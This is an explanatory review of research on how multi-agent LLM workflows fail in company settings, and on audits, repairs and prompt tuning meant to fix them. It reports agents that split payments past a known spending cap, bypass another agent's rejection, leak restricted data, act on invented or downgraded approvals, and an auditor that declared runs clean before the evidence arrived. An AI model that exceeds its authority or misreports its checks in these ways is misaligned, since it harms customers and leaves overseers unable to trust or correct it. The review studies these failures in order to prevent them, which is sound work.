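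The reviewers wrote something they privately judged to be false in only 3 of 480 runs. Whether they investigated at all mattered more. They opened none of the relevant records in 26 of the 120 runs with the vice-president and 3 of the 120 with the intern. Across all four conditions, they blamed the vendor in 37 of the 42 runs where they opened no relevant record, and in only 2 of the 438 where they opened at least one.

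The simulation also penalised the reviewer more for questioning the vice-president. Opening a restricted record used 20 minutes of a 30-minute deadline whoever made the claim, but it also added a "career-risk" point when the reporter was powerful. When the follow-up experiment tested title and power separately, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title alone didn't raise it. This result is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), as there were 12 runs per condition and two of the three models were chosen because they had been susceptible before.

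In a contract renewal meeting, a finance manager said he personally leaned towards an 18 per cent discount. Only a pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee. One agent summarised the meeting, and others updated the customer database, prepared a sales forecast and drafted an email. A sales agent then decided whether to send the email.

The first summary dropped the manager's uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases. The wrong decision status most often first appeared in the customer database, whose status field had only four values, none for a personal opinion without approval. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a database record and a summary that disagreed. The agent chose the version closer to a firm commitment 41 times and never flagged the contradiction.

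Later steps caught the error before the customer saw it in 60 of the 96 runs where a wrong status appeared, including 35 at the sales agent's decision. The 38 failures understate the risk to a customer who receives an email, because the sales agent sent one in only about 100 of the 150 runs, and more than a third of those emails were wrong.

Adding database fields for the approver's details didn't help. Wrong emails went out in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and 9 of 30 without them. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a completed approval field as evidence that someone has reviewed the request, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

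**Delegated question.** An employee asked an assistant agent an ordinary planning question, such as whether a project had funding for next quarter. The assistant couldn't read the relevant record, so it asked a specialist agent in HR, finance or security. The specialist could read the full record, including fields the employee had no right to see. In one finance case, it returned a vendor's sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed the figure on to the employee.

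The researchers deliberately chose a vulnerable design. The employee's permissions didn't accompany the request, the specialist's instructions encouraged complete answers and trust in colleagues, and the database tool didn't hide any fields. The result therefore shows how agents behave without these protections, and is weak evidence about a company that already has them.

The count also depends on how disclosures are detected. An LLM judge found disclosures in 70 of 90 runs, while a search for exact text from the restricted fields found them in 32. Most of the gap comes from paraphrases, such as "credential rotation" for part of a security plan. A search for phrases associated with each restricted field agreed with the judge in 84 runs and found 64 of its 70 disclosures. The true figure is therefore probably much closer to 70 than to 32.

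An orchestrator had to choose a legal, commercial or general reviewer for a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Only the legal reviewer could read the company policy that made a clause on data storage unacceptable. The reviewers rated their own suitability, and the orchestrator had no verified record of their skills.

The legal reviewer received 38 per cent of the contracts and caught the crucial clause in 84 per cent of its reviews. The general reviewer received 57 per cent and caught it in 35 per cent. But the orchestrator had a 12-hour deadline, and the researchers had prompted the legal reviewer to estimate that its reviews would take several days. Removing the deadline from the orchestrator's instructions reduced misrouting from 23 of 30 runs to 6. The original result was therefore partly due to a conflict between the company's requirements, which a human manager would also have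 found difficult.

A misrouted contract didn't always lead to a bad approval. The problem went undetected through the entire workflow, including the final approval, in only 6 of the 240 runs.

### Would a better model solve the problem?

All ten models produced four of the five failures, and six produced the fifth, falsely blaming the vendor. No model was the safest in every workflow. GPT-5.6 Terra had or tied for the lowest failure rate in the compensation, incident and contract workflows, but it disclosed restricted data in 6 of 9 runs. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed restricted data in 1 of 9 runs but misrouted the contract in 21 of 24.

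These individual rates are very imprecise. With six compensation runs per model, one more failure raises a model's rate by 17 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain the different rankings, Ma and colleagues simulated rankings in which the models had the same true order of safety in both workflows of each pair. The actual rankings agreed less than the median simulation for all ten pairs, and less than 97.5 per cent of simulations for six of them. A company therefore shouldn't assume that the safest model in one workflow will also be the safest in another.

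The workflows varied less than the models. There was only one outage and one contract, for instance. The experiments therefore show that the failures recur across models in the same situation, but not how often they would occur across different companies or with the strongest models, which the researchers left out.

### Did the agents lack information, or fail to use it?

An agent might break a workflow-wide rule because it can't see the necessary information, or because it has the information and doesn't act on it. A better model or prompt might be enough to fix the second problem, but it won't fix the first unless it leads the agent to look for the information elsewhere.

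Both problems appear in the compensation runs. The total exceeded the cap in 48 runs, including one that didn't count as an interaction failure. In 69 per cent of these runs, the agent whose payment crossed the cap already had the earlier total in its context. Only 12.5 per cent of the agents that crossed the cap had searched the company's policies, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap.

The agents stayed within their 20-dollar authority but not within the handbook's limits, which also applied to them and expressly prohibited splitting payments to get around the cap. An employee who saw the 40-dollar total and paid more without checking the policy would be partly at fault. Ma and colleagues call such cases informed noncompliance, but still count them as interaction failures because the violation requires payments from several agents.

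Kurady and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires every step to perform its own function correctly. Some of the 47 runs might not meet it. The clearest case is still the one in *Global Coherence*, where two agents draw on the same budget at the same time and neither can see the other's payment. The EAIR agents paid one after another and could look up the history, so a more careful agent could have stopped in time.

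On the delegated questions, the specialists' failure to check permissions is weaker evidence of carelessness, because they had little reason to know that they could check. They had a tool that could confirm who had asked the question and which fields that person could see, but it was described only as a way to send a question to the agent that had delegated the task. Specialists used it eight times across six of the 90 runs, always to ask about business matters and always after they had read the restricted record.

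### How the audit and repair procedure works

Ma and colleagues also built a four-step procedure in which three more agents use a failed run to change the workflow.

1. An auditor agent reads the trace together with the company's policies, permissions and documents, including documents that no agent opened during the run. It doesn't see the name of the risk under study or the correct answer. It reports where the failure began, how it spread, what harm resulted and what needs to change, and supports each claim with quotations from the trace.
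2. A repair agent edits the workflow. It can add checks, change permissions or rewrite instructions, but it can't replace the models, remove agents, change the task or alter the scoring.
3. A reviewer agent compares the old and new versions. If the change doesn't fix the problem, adds a new risk or is needlessly complicated, the reviewer sends it back with the changes it requires.
4. The researchers run the new workflow again, and the auditor examines the new traces.

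In one discount run, the auditor began with the manager's tentative remark and cited each later step that changed it. A summary dropped the remark's uncertainty, the database recorded the request as reviewed, and the customer received an email stating that the company had approved the discount. Someone reading only the email could see the claim was false but not where it started.

The researchers tested the auditor on 100 traces, 44 of which contained a known failure. It found a problem in all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, but these weren't necessarily false alarms, because a workflow can respect the cap and still break another rule. GPT-5 mini reviewed these additional findings and judged all of them to be supported, though this is weak confirmation because the reviewer was another LLM.

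The structured report mainly made the findings easier to check. With a short prompt and no required format, the same model also reported problems in all 44 traces, but only 42 of its 87 findings cited evidence that software could locate in the trace. With the full format, 80 of 81 findings did. Each audit took about seven minutes and 304,000 input tokens on average, so auditing every run would take a lot of time and computation.

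The choice of auditor still matters. Grok 4.20 Reasoning reported problems in only 18 of the 44 traces. Its own traces show that it sometimes requested information from the record but marked the run as clean before the information arrived. A company could use other methods of tracing faults to check an auditor's conclusions.

### What happened after the repairs

The researchers applied the repair procedure to one finding from each workflow, then ran each repaired workflow 20 times with new cases. The target failure occurred in 3 of these 100 runs.

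| Workflow | Main change | Target failure after repair | Further findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Software adds up all payments to the customer before each new payment | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| Incident review | An independent check compares the finding with the evidence before the agent can record it | 0 of 20 | 8 |
| Discount request | A stricter check on approval status takes place before the email goes out | 3 of 20 | 12 |
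| Delegated question | The employee's identity and permitted fields accompany each request | 0 of 20 | 1 |
| Contract review | The workflow requires evidence of a legal review of the current contract before anyone can sign | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The compensation repair is the most convincing because it adds a runtime check, a test that software applies before an action takes effect, so the agents no longer need to remember the cap. The repair for delegated questions also relies on software. In one retest, the software rejected three incomplete requests before they reached the specialist, and the assistant used public information to answer that the funding decision was still pending.

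The discount repair relied more on the agents than the other repairs did, and it was the only one that didn't stop its target failure from recurring. In the three remaining failures, an old summary overwrote a real approval or an earlier record listed an unapproved discount as approved. The agents still had no single authoritative record of the decision to compare with the email.

All 100 retests used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had exceeded the cap in 2 of 6 original compensation runs, which gives a small baseline for that repair. It wasn't among the ten models in the other four original experiments, and the researchers don't report how often it failed in those workflows before the repairs. This matters in the incident review because GPT-5.6 Terra never falsely blamed the vendor even before the repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol might not have done so either. Even a true failure rate of 16 per cent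 would be statistically compatible with no failures in 20 runs.

Some of the evidence that the repaired workflows still did useful work is weak. Every contract in the retests had a serious defect, and the workflow correctly escalated all 20, but a faulty check that escalated every contract would have produced the same result. For the delegated questions, an answer needed only one relevant keyword to count as useful.

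The 30 further findings show that fixing one failure can leave or create others. The researchers classified 14 as other interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as problems without proven harm. In some compensation runs, the finance agent rejected a request, and another service agent then made the payment on its own authority. The new check allowed the payment because the total stayed below 40 dollars, even though the service agent had bypassed the finance agent's decision.

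In the incident workflow, by contrast, all eight findings were operational failures, mainly because the evidence check blocked well-supported reports. With the final version of the independent evidence check, the agents completed all 20 reports correctly. However, the audits established 14 other interaction risks in the compensation and discount workflows. Ma and colleagues accept a repair only if no material interaction failure remains unresolved, so neither workflow meets their standard yet.

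The repairs combined software with instructions to the agents. The one for delegated questions, for example, also told the specialist to return only the fields the employee could see. Ma and colleagues didn't test such instructions separately or try putting the cap in the compensation agents' prompts, so their results don't show how many of the failures better prompts alone would have prevented.

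## How much does improving each agent's prompt help?

Better prompts usually help a team of agents a little, but the effect ranges from large gains to large losses. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tuned prompts automatically on nine tasks. A single agent's average score rose by 4.2 percentage points, while the averages for four kinds of team changed by −0.5 to +2.3 points. Tuning a team's prompts together can work better than tuning each one separately. But no prompt can supply information that an agent can't reach, and an instruction can't guarantee that agents will always follow a rule.

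The prompt-tuning experiments measure task success, such as correct answers and working code, but not whether a team of agents keeps to a shared spending cap. They therefore answer only part of the question that Ma and colleagues left open by repairing their workflows with software and instructions together.

### How automatic prompt optimisation works

Developers write most agents' prompts by hand and revise them when something goes wrong. In automatic prompt optimisation, software revises the prompts. This method changes the prompt but leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model it rents from someone else.

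GEPA is an optimiser for single agents that Bai and Shi adapted for teams. It works in a loop:

1. The agent answers three example questions with its current prompt, and the software saves the traces.
2. A scoring program marks each answer and adds written feedback.
3. A second, larger model reads the prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The revised prompt joins a pool of candidates. The loop starts again from one of the best candidates, until the budget runs out or further rounds bring no improvement.

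Bai and Shi used 25 examples to revise the prompts and another 25 to choose between them. A new prompt replaced the original only if it scored higher on the second set. They then tested the chosen prompts on questions the optimiser had never used.

The revisions are often mundane. In a test of calling software functions, the new prompt told agents to write 3.0 instead of 3 wherever a function expects a decimal. In HotpotQA, a test whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it told agents to give names in full, such as "Cincinnati metropolitan area". That example probably came from a training question, and advice that suits 25 examples may not suit a hundred others. Neither revision raised its team's score, which stayed at 88 per cent in function calling and fell from 27 to 26 in HotpotQA.

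### Why a team is harder to tune

Changing one agent's prompt changes what that agent passes to the next. If the intake agent on the garage claim starts to write longer records, an assessor whose prompt suits short ones may do worse, even though the longer records contain more information. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, call this local-global misalignment, where an agent follows its own instructions perfectly but its output misleads the agents after it.

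The final score also doesn't show which prompt improved or worsened the result. If the insurer pays the wrong amount, the score is the same whether the intake agent left out a document or the assessor misread it. A test can check the payout against a known correct amount, but there is rarely a correct version of the intake agent's notes to check against.

A made-up example with two agents shows how tuning can get stuck. The intake agent's prompt can ask for short notes or full notes. The assessor's prompt can suit short notes, by telling it to look up missing details, or full notes, by telling it to rely on what the notes contain. Suppose the four combinations succeed at these rates:

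| | Assessor tuned for short notes | Assessor tuned for full notes |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent tuned for short notes | 80% | 60% |
| Intake agent tuned for full notes | 60% | 90% |

The mixed pairs do badly because the assessor's prompt was tuned for a different kind of note from the one it receives. An assessor tuned for short notes misses details buried in long ones, and one tuned for full notes doesn't look up what short notes omit.

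Suppose both agents start with prompts for short notes, the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the optimiser changes one prompt at a time. It tries full notes for the intake agent, but the success rate drops to 60 per cent, so it rejects the change. Changing only the assessor's prompt has the same result. A second pass would repeat these results because neither prompt has changed, so the team stays at 80 per cent although 90 is possible. This is called a local optimum. To escape it, the optimiser must change both prompts in one step or accept a temporary drop in the success rate.

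Testing every combination of prompts becomes impractical as the team grows. With ten candidate prompts for each agent, a team of two has 100 combinations, a team of three has 1,000 and a team of ten has 10 billion. Each combination also needs enough runs to give a reliable score.

### Results on nine tasks

Bai and Shi's nine tasks cover reasoning, coding and tool use, with three of each. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with its extended reasoning switched off, and a larger Qwen model revised their prompts. The main optimiser, MAS-GEPA, revises one agent's prompt at a time and keeps the others fixed. The larger model receives the team's final result as well as that agent's trace, but MAS-GEPA could still get stuck as in the two-agent example.

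| Topology | Average score before tuning | After | Change | Range across the nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 | −3.3 to +14.0 |
| Independent agents that vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 | −16.0 to +6.0 |
| Chain | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 | −6.6 to +9.0 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 | −9.0 to +14.0 |
| Peers that exchange messages | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 | 0.0 to +12.0 |

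The single agent gained the most, but it started from the lowest score and so had more room to improve. Even before tuning, every kind of team scored higher than the tuned single agent, though the teams used more computation because they ran several agents on each question.

The results behind the averages vary widely between tasks. Peer teams improved on three tasks and didn't change on the other six. Independent agents fell from 76 to 60 per cent on competition mathematics, and without that one result their average would have risen by about 1.5 points. The prompts behind this loss had beaten the old ones on 25 examples, as the optimiser requires before it adopts new prompts, so a sample of that size is evidently too small to rule out a bad change.

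Bai and Shi also tuned teams built with existing frameworks. The largest gain was 24 points, for a chain built with the CrewAI framework that rose from 60 to 84 per cent on function calling. A chain built with another framework, LangGraph, scored 84 per cent on the same test without tuning, and tuning lowered its score to 80. On a set of programming problems, the CrewAI chain rose from 62 to 80 per cent, while the LangGraph chain rose from 82 to 84. The largest gains therefore seem to come mostly from repairing a weak starting point, so a company with carefully written prompts should expect less.

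On these existing frameworks, tuning the prompts raised scores by an average of 4.3 points on tool use, 3.7 on coding and 1.3 on reasoning. Bai and Shi suggest that prompts help more when they can specify the output exactly and software can check it, as with a function call or code. In a reasoning task, an error in one step is harder to spot and may spread to later steps. They didn't test this explanation separately.

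Larger teams gained less from prompt tuning. On HotpotQA and a programming test, the average change was +2.4 points with two agents, +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. Much of the decline came from orchestrated teams on HotpotQA, where tuning cut the score of a ten-agent team from 17 to 5 per cent.

The same two tests also compared message formats. Agents wrote free text, text under set headings or a structured record with fixed fields.

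| Message format | Before tuning | After MAS-GEPA | After MAS-MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Set headings | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Fixed fields | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

Bai and Shi conclude that structured messages give prompt tuning more room to improve results. Teams using fixed fields did gain the most, but they also started with the lowest scores. After tuning with MAS-GEPA, they still scored slightly below the teams that used free text. They scored clearly higher only with the second optimiser, MAS-MIPRO. The paper describes MAS-MIPRO inconsistently, as tuning agents one after another in the main text and as searching across combinations of prompts in the appendix. It is therefore unclear whether joint tuning explains its better results.

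Bai and Shi report no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences are hard to interpret. Scores on the software repair test move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests that it has only 30 problems. One more solved problem would account for the orchestrated team's entire gain on that test. Even with 100 questions, a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points. The gap between the single agent's gain of 4.2 points and the peer teams' gain of 2.3 could therefore be due to chance.

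### Tuning prompts to work together

Two other methods try to account for how agents affect one another. *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents MASS, a method from Google and the University of Cambridge that alternates between optimising prompts and optimising topology in three stages.

MASS first tunes the prompt of a single agent, then the prompts of small groups, such as two agents that answer and a third that debates their answers. It then searches for a good way to combine these groups. To narrow the search, it divides each group's score by the tuned single agent's score and picks groups with higher ratios more often. Many groups don't beat the single agent. On HotpotQA, only debate did, by about 3 per cent. In the last stage, MASS keeps the best combination and tunes all the prompts together. In the two-agent example, this stage could try full notes for both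 agents at once and reach 90 per cent.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, MASS averaged 78.8 per cent on eight tests of reasoning, reading and coding. A single agent with an untuned prompt averaged 65.3 per cent, and a debating team with untuned prompts averaged 70.3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found that the best tuned group beat a tuned single agent by about 6 points, then the topology search added about 3 points and joint tuning added about 2.

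The 6 points combine the effect of better prompts with the effect of replacing one agent with several. The last 2 points are better evidence about joint tuning, because the topology was already fixed and the prompts had already been tuned once.

MASPO, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, keeps the topology fixed. Its name refers to joint prompt optimisation, but it changes one agent's prompt at a time. What is joint is the way it scores each change. An LLM judge compares the outputs from the old and new prompts, and MASPO combines the results:

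score = 0.4 × *own* + 0.4 × *next* + 0.2 × *final*

Here *own* is the share of test cases in which the judge prefers the new version of the agent's own output. *Next* and *final* are the same measure for the next agent's output and the team's final answer. If there are several next agents, MASPO averages over them. A judge can compare two versions without a correct answer, so MASPO can also score agents in the middle of a workflow.

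Sometimes an agent's output improves but the next agent's output or the final answer doesn't. MASPO saves these cases and shows them to the model that writes the revisions. MASPO revises one agent's prompt for three rounds, moves on to the next agent, and goes through the whole team three times. When it returns to an agent, it scores the saved prompts again because the agent's input has changed.

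It is unclear whether MASPO would escape the trap in the two-agent example. The judge would probably score the full notes higher but the assessor's resulting decisions lower. Whether the prompt for full notes survives until the assessor's turn depends on which effect is larger. MASPO keeps two candidate prompts for each agent, which makes it more likely to survive.

Wang and colleagues tested the prompt optimiser MASPO with Qwen3-8B on six tests of mathematics, science and coding. The average score of a chain of agents rose from 65.3 to 70.4 per cent, and that of a hierarchical team from 68.3 to 71.1. The best rival optimiser, which evaluates each agent's output in isolation, reached 66.6 and 69.0. With as many calls to the revising model as MASPO, it still reached only 67.9 on the chain, so extra computation doesn't fully explain the difference.

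When the researchers removed the effects on other agents from the score, the chain's average fell by 2.6 points, to 67.8. Scores fell on all six tests, but almost half of the total loss came from one set of graduate-level science questions. The evidence that the saved conflict cases help is weaker. Without them the average fell by 0.7 points, but the average on the five tests other than the science questions rose slightly.

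| Method | What it can change | How it judges a new prompt | Measured benefit of its joint step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-GEPA | One agent's prompt at a time | The team's final score | Not tested |
| MASS | Prompts and topology, with all prompts together at the end | The team's final score | About 2 points |
| MASPO | One agent's prompt at a time | A judge's view of the agent's output, the next agent's output and the final answer | 2.6 points |

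The two benefits come from different models and tests, so they don't show which method is better. In both cases, accounting for the other agents helped by a few points.

The gains may be smaller with newer models. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), from the same institute, ran MASPO on orchestrated teams with five recent models, from Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MASPO beat untuned prompts by only 1.4 to 1.6 points on average, and the tuned teams cost about 12 to 13 per cent more to run. The topology and most of the tests also differed from those in the original study, so the newer models are only one possible reason for the smaller gains.

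### The case for prompts

Improving prompts still compares well with other changes to a team. Zhou and colleagues call prompts "an influential design component". On mathematics problems, they found that tuning one agent's prompt improved accuracy more than adding agents with standard prompts, for the same number of tokens. The gains from adding those agents also levelled off sooner. They conclude that developers should improve individual agents before combining them.

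A more controlled comparison comes from Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*. They used teams of agents to predict the star ratings that people give to products and books, and the share of a simulated population that wears masks each day. They ran four approaches ten times each with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. Lower errors are better:

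| What the method changed | Average error, star ratings | Average error, mask-wearing |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow only | 0.456 | 0.0686 |
| Workflow first, then prompts | 0.510 | 0.1795 |
| Prompts only | 0.301 | 0.0232 |
| Both throughout | 0.257 | 0.0217 |

Changing only the prompts worked nearly as well as changing both the prompts and the workflow. The difference was not statistically significant for star ratings, and it was significant but tiny for mask-wearing. On both tasks, changing only the prompts gave a lower average error than changing only the workflow.

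Choosing the workflow first gave a poor result even though that method also tunes the prompts. Nair and colleagues explain that it picks a workflow while the prompts are still generic, and the workflow that works best with poor prompts may not be the best with good ones. MASS reduces this problem by tuning prompts before it searches for a topology. In Zhou and colleagues' own test on HotpotQA, the search did worse when they skipped the initial tuning.

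Prompts are also easier to change than the rest of a workflow. Bai and Shi point out that safety, compliance and audit requirements often prevent a company from changing a workflow's topology. One complete run of Nair and colleagues' method cost about 4 to 6 dollars, although longer business tasks would cost more. Prompts tuned on one model can also help another. When Wang and colleagues gave prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B to teams built on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both teams' average scores rose by about 2 points. A company could therefore tune prompts on a cheap model, then check them on the model it plans to use.

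### What better prompts can't fix

Before tuning prompts, a company needs to know what kind of failure it has. Joint tuning is a reasonable remedy for poor coordination, where each agent has the information and tools it needs but the prompts don't fit together. The two-agent example is this kind of failure, because the assessor can already find every detail it needs in the notes or look it up.

A better prompt can't give an agent information it has no access to or add a step the workflow lacks. When two agents spend from one budget at the same moment, rewording their prompts won't let either see the other's payment. If the agents can read a ledger, the company can prompt them to check it first, but two agents checking at the same time could still both see the old total. If they can't read one, the company has to change the workflow, for example by including another field in the handoff, giving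 an agent access to a record or adding a step that reserves the money.

Yue and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They note that better prompts can sometimes rescue a weak workflow, but a developer can also add a verifier, such as a set of software tests, or remove redundant messages between agents. Cemri and colleagues made this kind of change when they added an extra checking step to ChatDev.

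An agent can also lack the ability to do its part, and Cai and colleagues note that "prompt edits cannot supply missing capabilities". In their tests, the best prompt tuning raised the average for Qwen3.5-9B from 62.4 to 64.0 per cent. The larger Qwen3.5-27B averaged 66.8 per cent with untuned prompts, at about four times the running cost. The company may not need the larger model for every role. Cai and colleagues reached 70.4 per cent by choosing prompts and models together for each role. This was slightly above the best team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout, at about 15 per cent of that team's running cost.

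An instruction can make an agent more likely to follow a rule, but it can't guarantee that the agent will follow it every time. If an agent follows a payment rule in 99 per cent of cases, an insurer with 1,000 claims should expect about ten breaches. Tuning the prompt on a small sample would probably not reveal the problem, since a prompt with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 78 per cent chance of passing all of 25 independent examples.

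Optimisers can also remove a rule from an agent's prompt. One of Bai and Shi's software repair teams included a navigator agent that searched the code on behalf of a manager agent. The navigator's original prompt listed only tools for reading and searching, and included an instruction not to edit files. The tuned prompt omitted that instruction and listed tools for writing files and running commands. The test counted only whether the team's fix worked, so dropping the rule carried no penalty.

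Bai and Shi say they kept the available tools fixed during tuning. If the software gave the navigator only its original tools, the navigator still couldn't edit files, whatever instructions were in its new prompt. If the instruction had been the only safeguard, tuning would have removed it.

Some instructions work well. In one experiment on handoffs, a prompt telling agents to check authorisation succeeded. A company can also keep important rules out of the text that an optimiser may rewrite, or give a score of zero to any run that breaks one. These measures reduce the risk, but a spending cap still needs a runtime check like the one in Ma and colleagues' compensation repair.

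## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

A handoff can omit a fact, or state it in a way that doesn't change what the next agent does. Suppose a reviewer agent finds that a document can't leave the company until the security team approves it. If the handoff omits this requirement, the next agent doesn't know that approval is missing. The next agent does know if the handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, but it may send the document anyway.

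A company can catch many omissions by requiring certain fields in every handoff, but not errors where an agent mentions an approval and misstates its importance.

### From requirement to formality

In the security example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an employee wants to share a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. The summary is redacted but still contains non-public material, so company policy requires a security review.

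The reviewer agent reports that approval is missing and that the safe next step is to request it. A second agent writes the handoff and calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The executor agent acknowledges that approval is still missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues describe such a requirement with four fields.

| Field | Question it answers | What the reviewer found | What the handoff conveyed |
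|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Must the action wait? | Don't send the summary | Send it |
| Unmet condition | What has to happen first? | Approval from the security review | Approval is a formality for later |
| Responsible authority | Who can resolve it? | The security reviewers | Not stated |
| Permitted fallback | What may the agent do meanwhile? | Request approval | Not stated |

The last column still mentions approval but no longer links the missing approval to the ban on sending. Sun and colleagues count a requirement as preserved only if the handoff still makes the action depend on meeting it. They count it as deactivated if the handoff turns it into a caveat, defers it or leaves out what the next agent needs. Their main figures therefore combine facts that are missing with facts that are present but no longer constrain the action.

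### What happened in 1,296 handoffs

The researchers wrote synthetic company tasks on topics such as restricted documents, customer data exports and changes to audit logs. In each task, a reviewer agent with the full policy identified the problem, another agent wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The executor saw the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the full policy or the true approval status.

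The main experiment has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer had found the problem in every episode, so a later failure can't be due to the reviewer missing it. The permissions stayed the same, and only the way the agent wrote the handoff varied.

| How the agent wrote the handoff | Episodes | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the requirement on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
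| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the record repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed the record but kept set fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the requirement into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated compression damaged more handoffs than deferring the approval did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The amount of damage to a record is therefore a poor guide to how often the next agent will do something wrong.

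Compression also removed or weakened basic information, including the stop status in 86 per cent of the repeatedly compressed handoffs and the unmet condition in 74 per cent. Unlike the executor in the vendor example, many of these executors probably had too little information to recognise the problem.

These rates don't predict how often ordinary handoffs fail, because each condition deliberately put pressure on the requirement. In the repeated compression condition, one model simulated every stage in a single response, so separate agents never passed the record along. A test with separate agents in AutoGen and LangGraph gave similar results, but it had only eight episodes per condition in each framework.

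Across all conditions, including direct transfer, the rate of forbidden actions varied by model, from zero with GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro using extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini still weakened or lost the requirement in 22.7 per cent of its episodes.

The automatic scoring relied partly on labels from the agents that wrote the handoffs. As a check, five other LLMs judged 240 handoffs without knowing how the agents had produced them. Their majority verdict matched the automatic score in 93 per cent of cases on whether the requirement still restricted action. It matched in only 65 per cent of cases on whether the handoff named a responsible authority, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

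### Repairing the record or the reader

Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through each of two versions of the executor, for 128 runs per test. They restored fields to the handoff in some tests, and in others left it unchanged and altered the executor's instructions or the information available to it.

| Change | Executor recognised the requirement | Forbidden action |
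|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the condition, the authority or the fallback | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |
| Executor prompted to check authorisation, handoff unchanged | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Besides adding background information, the full repair updated the status labels and replaced the recommended action with the permitted fallback, so it came close to telling the executor what to do. The jump from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent therefore shows that a clear instruction to stop works when it reaches the executor, which is less surprising than the size of the jump might suggest.

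A fact can survive a handoff without restricting what the next agent does. The best evidence comes from a companion experiment that restored one field of the handoff record at a time. With nothing restored, executors chose the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of 64 episodes. When the unmet condition was restored, every handoff stated that approval was missing, but the rate fell only to 73.4 per cent. Restoring only the stop status, which made clear that the action had to wait, reduced the rate to zero.

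The prompt to check authorisation worked nearly as well as the full repair, but it did not change the handoffs, only 4.7 per cent of which preserved the requirement. A company that tested only the final action would see almost no problem with the workflow.

The damaged record can still cause trouble later. Suppose an executor refuses to send the vendor summary, and a planning agent then uses the same handoff to schedule next week's work. Unless the planning agent also has the new prompt, it may treat the approval as a formality and schedule the summary for release. An auditor reading the record would also struggle to explain why the executor stopped, so a company needs to check handoffs as well as final actions.

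A serious objection to the forbidden-action rates of 60.8 and 31.9 per cent is that they partly reflect the executor's instructions. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker or a duty to check approval, and not to let caveats block an action. An executor that read "formality" and sent the summary was following those instructions. Executors that check approvals themselves would probably do better.

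The objection doesn't apply to the damage to the handoffs, because the agents wrote the handoffs before the executor acted. The policy is also realistic for some workflows. For example, the payment agent on the garage claim sees only the approved amount and the bank details, so it has to trust the assessor unless the insurer gives it another way to check.

### Summaries that drop rules and invent approvals

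An agent also hands work to itself when its context window fills up. The software has the model summarise its work and then discards most of the history, and the model continues from the summary. This is called context compaction, and it can lose information in the same ways as a handoff between two agents.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks long enough that their context had to be summarised, or compacted, many times. One task, rebuilding a program, prohibited copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. For two models with large context windows, changing when the software triggered compaction made no measurable difference to task scores.

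In records of real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents could reread their code on disk, but those instructions existed only in the conversation. An insurer could face the same problem if the claim amount is in a database but the instruction "don't contact the customer before Monday" is only in a message.

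Summaries can also add approvals and restrictions that are not in force. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. In one case, a man approved a change and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the summary still listed the change as conditionally approved. The agent that took over made the change in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false statement with neutral text.

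Such errors were rare. In new test cases, two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 0.1 per cent of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3 per cent by gpt-oss-20b. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent, respectively. The true rates may be higher because the readers checked only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Both models are small, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones.

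False approvals had serious effects when they did occur. Across 120 replays, replacing the false approval with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. A later set of 48 replays showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11. The test Chu had planned in advance found no significant effect of invented restrictions on whether the successor asked for confirmation.

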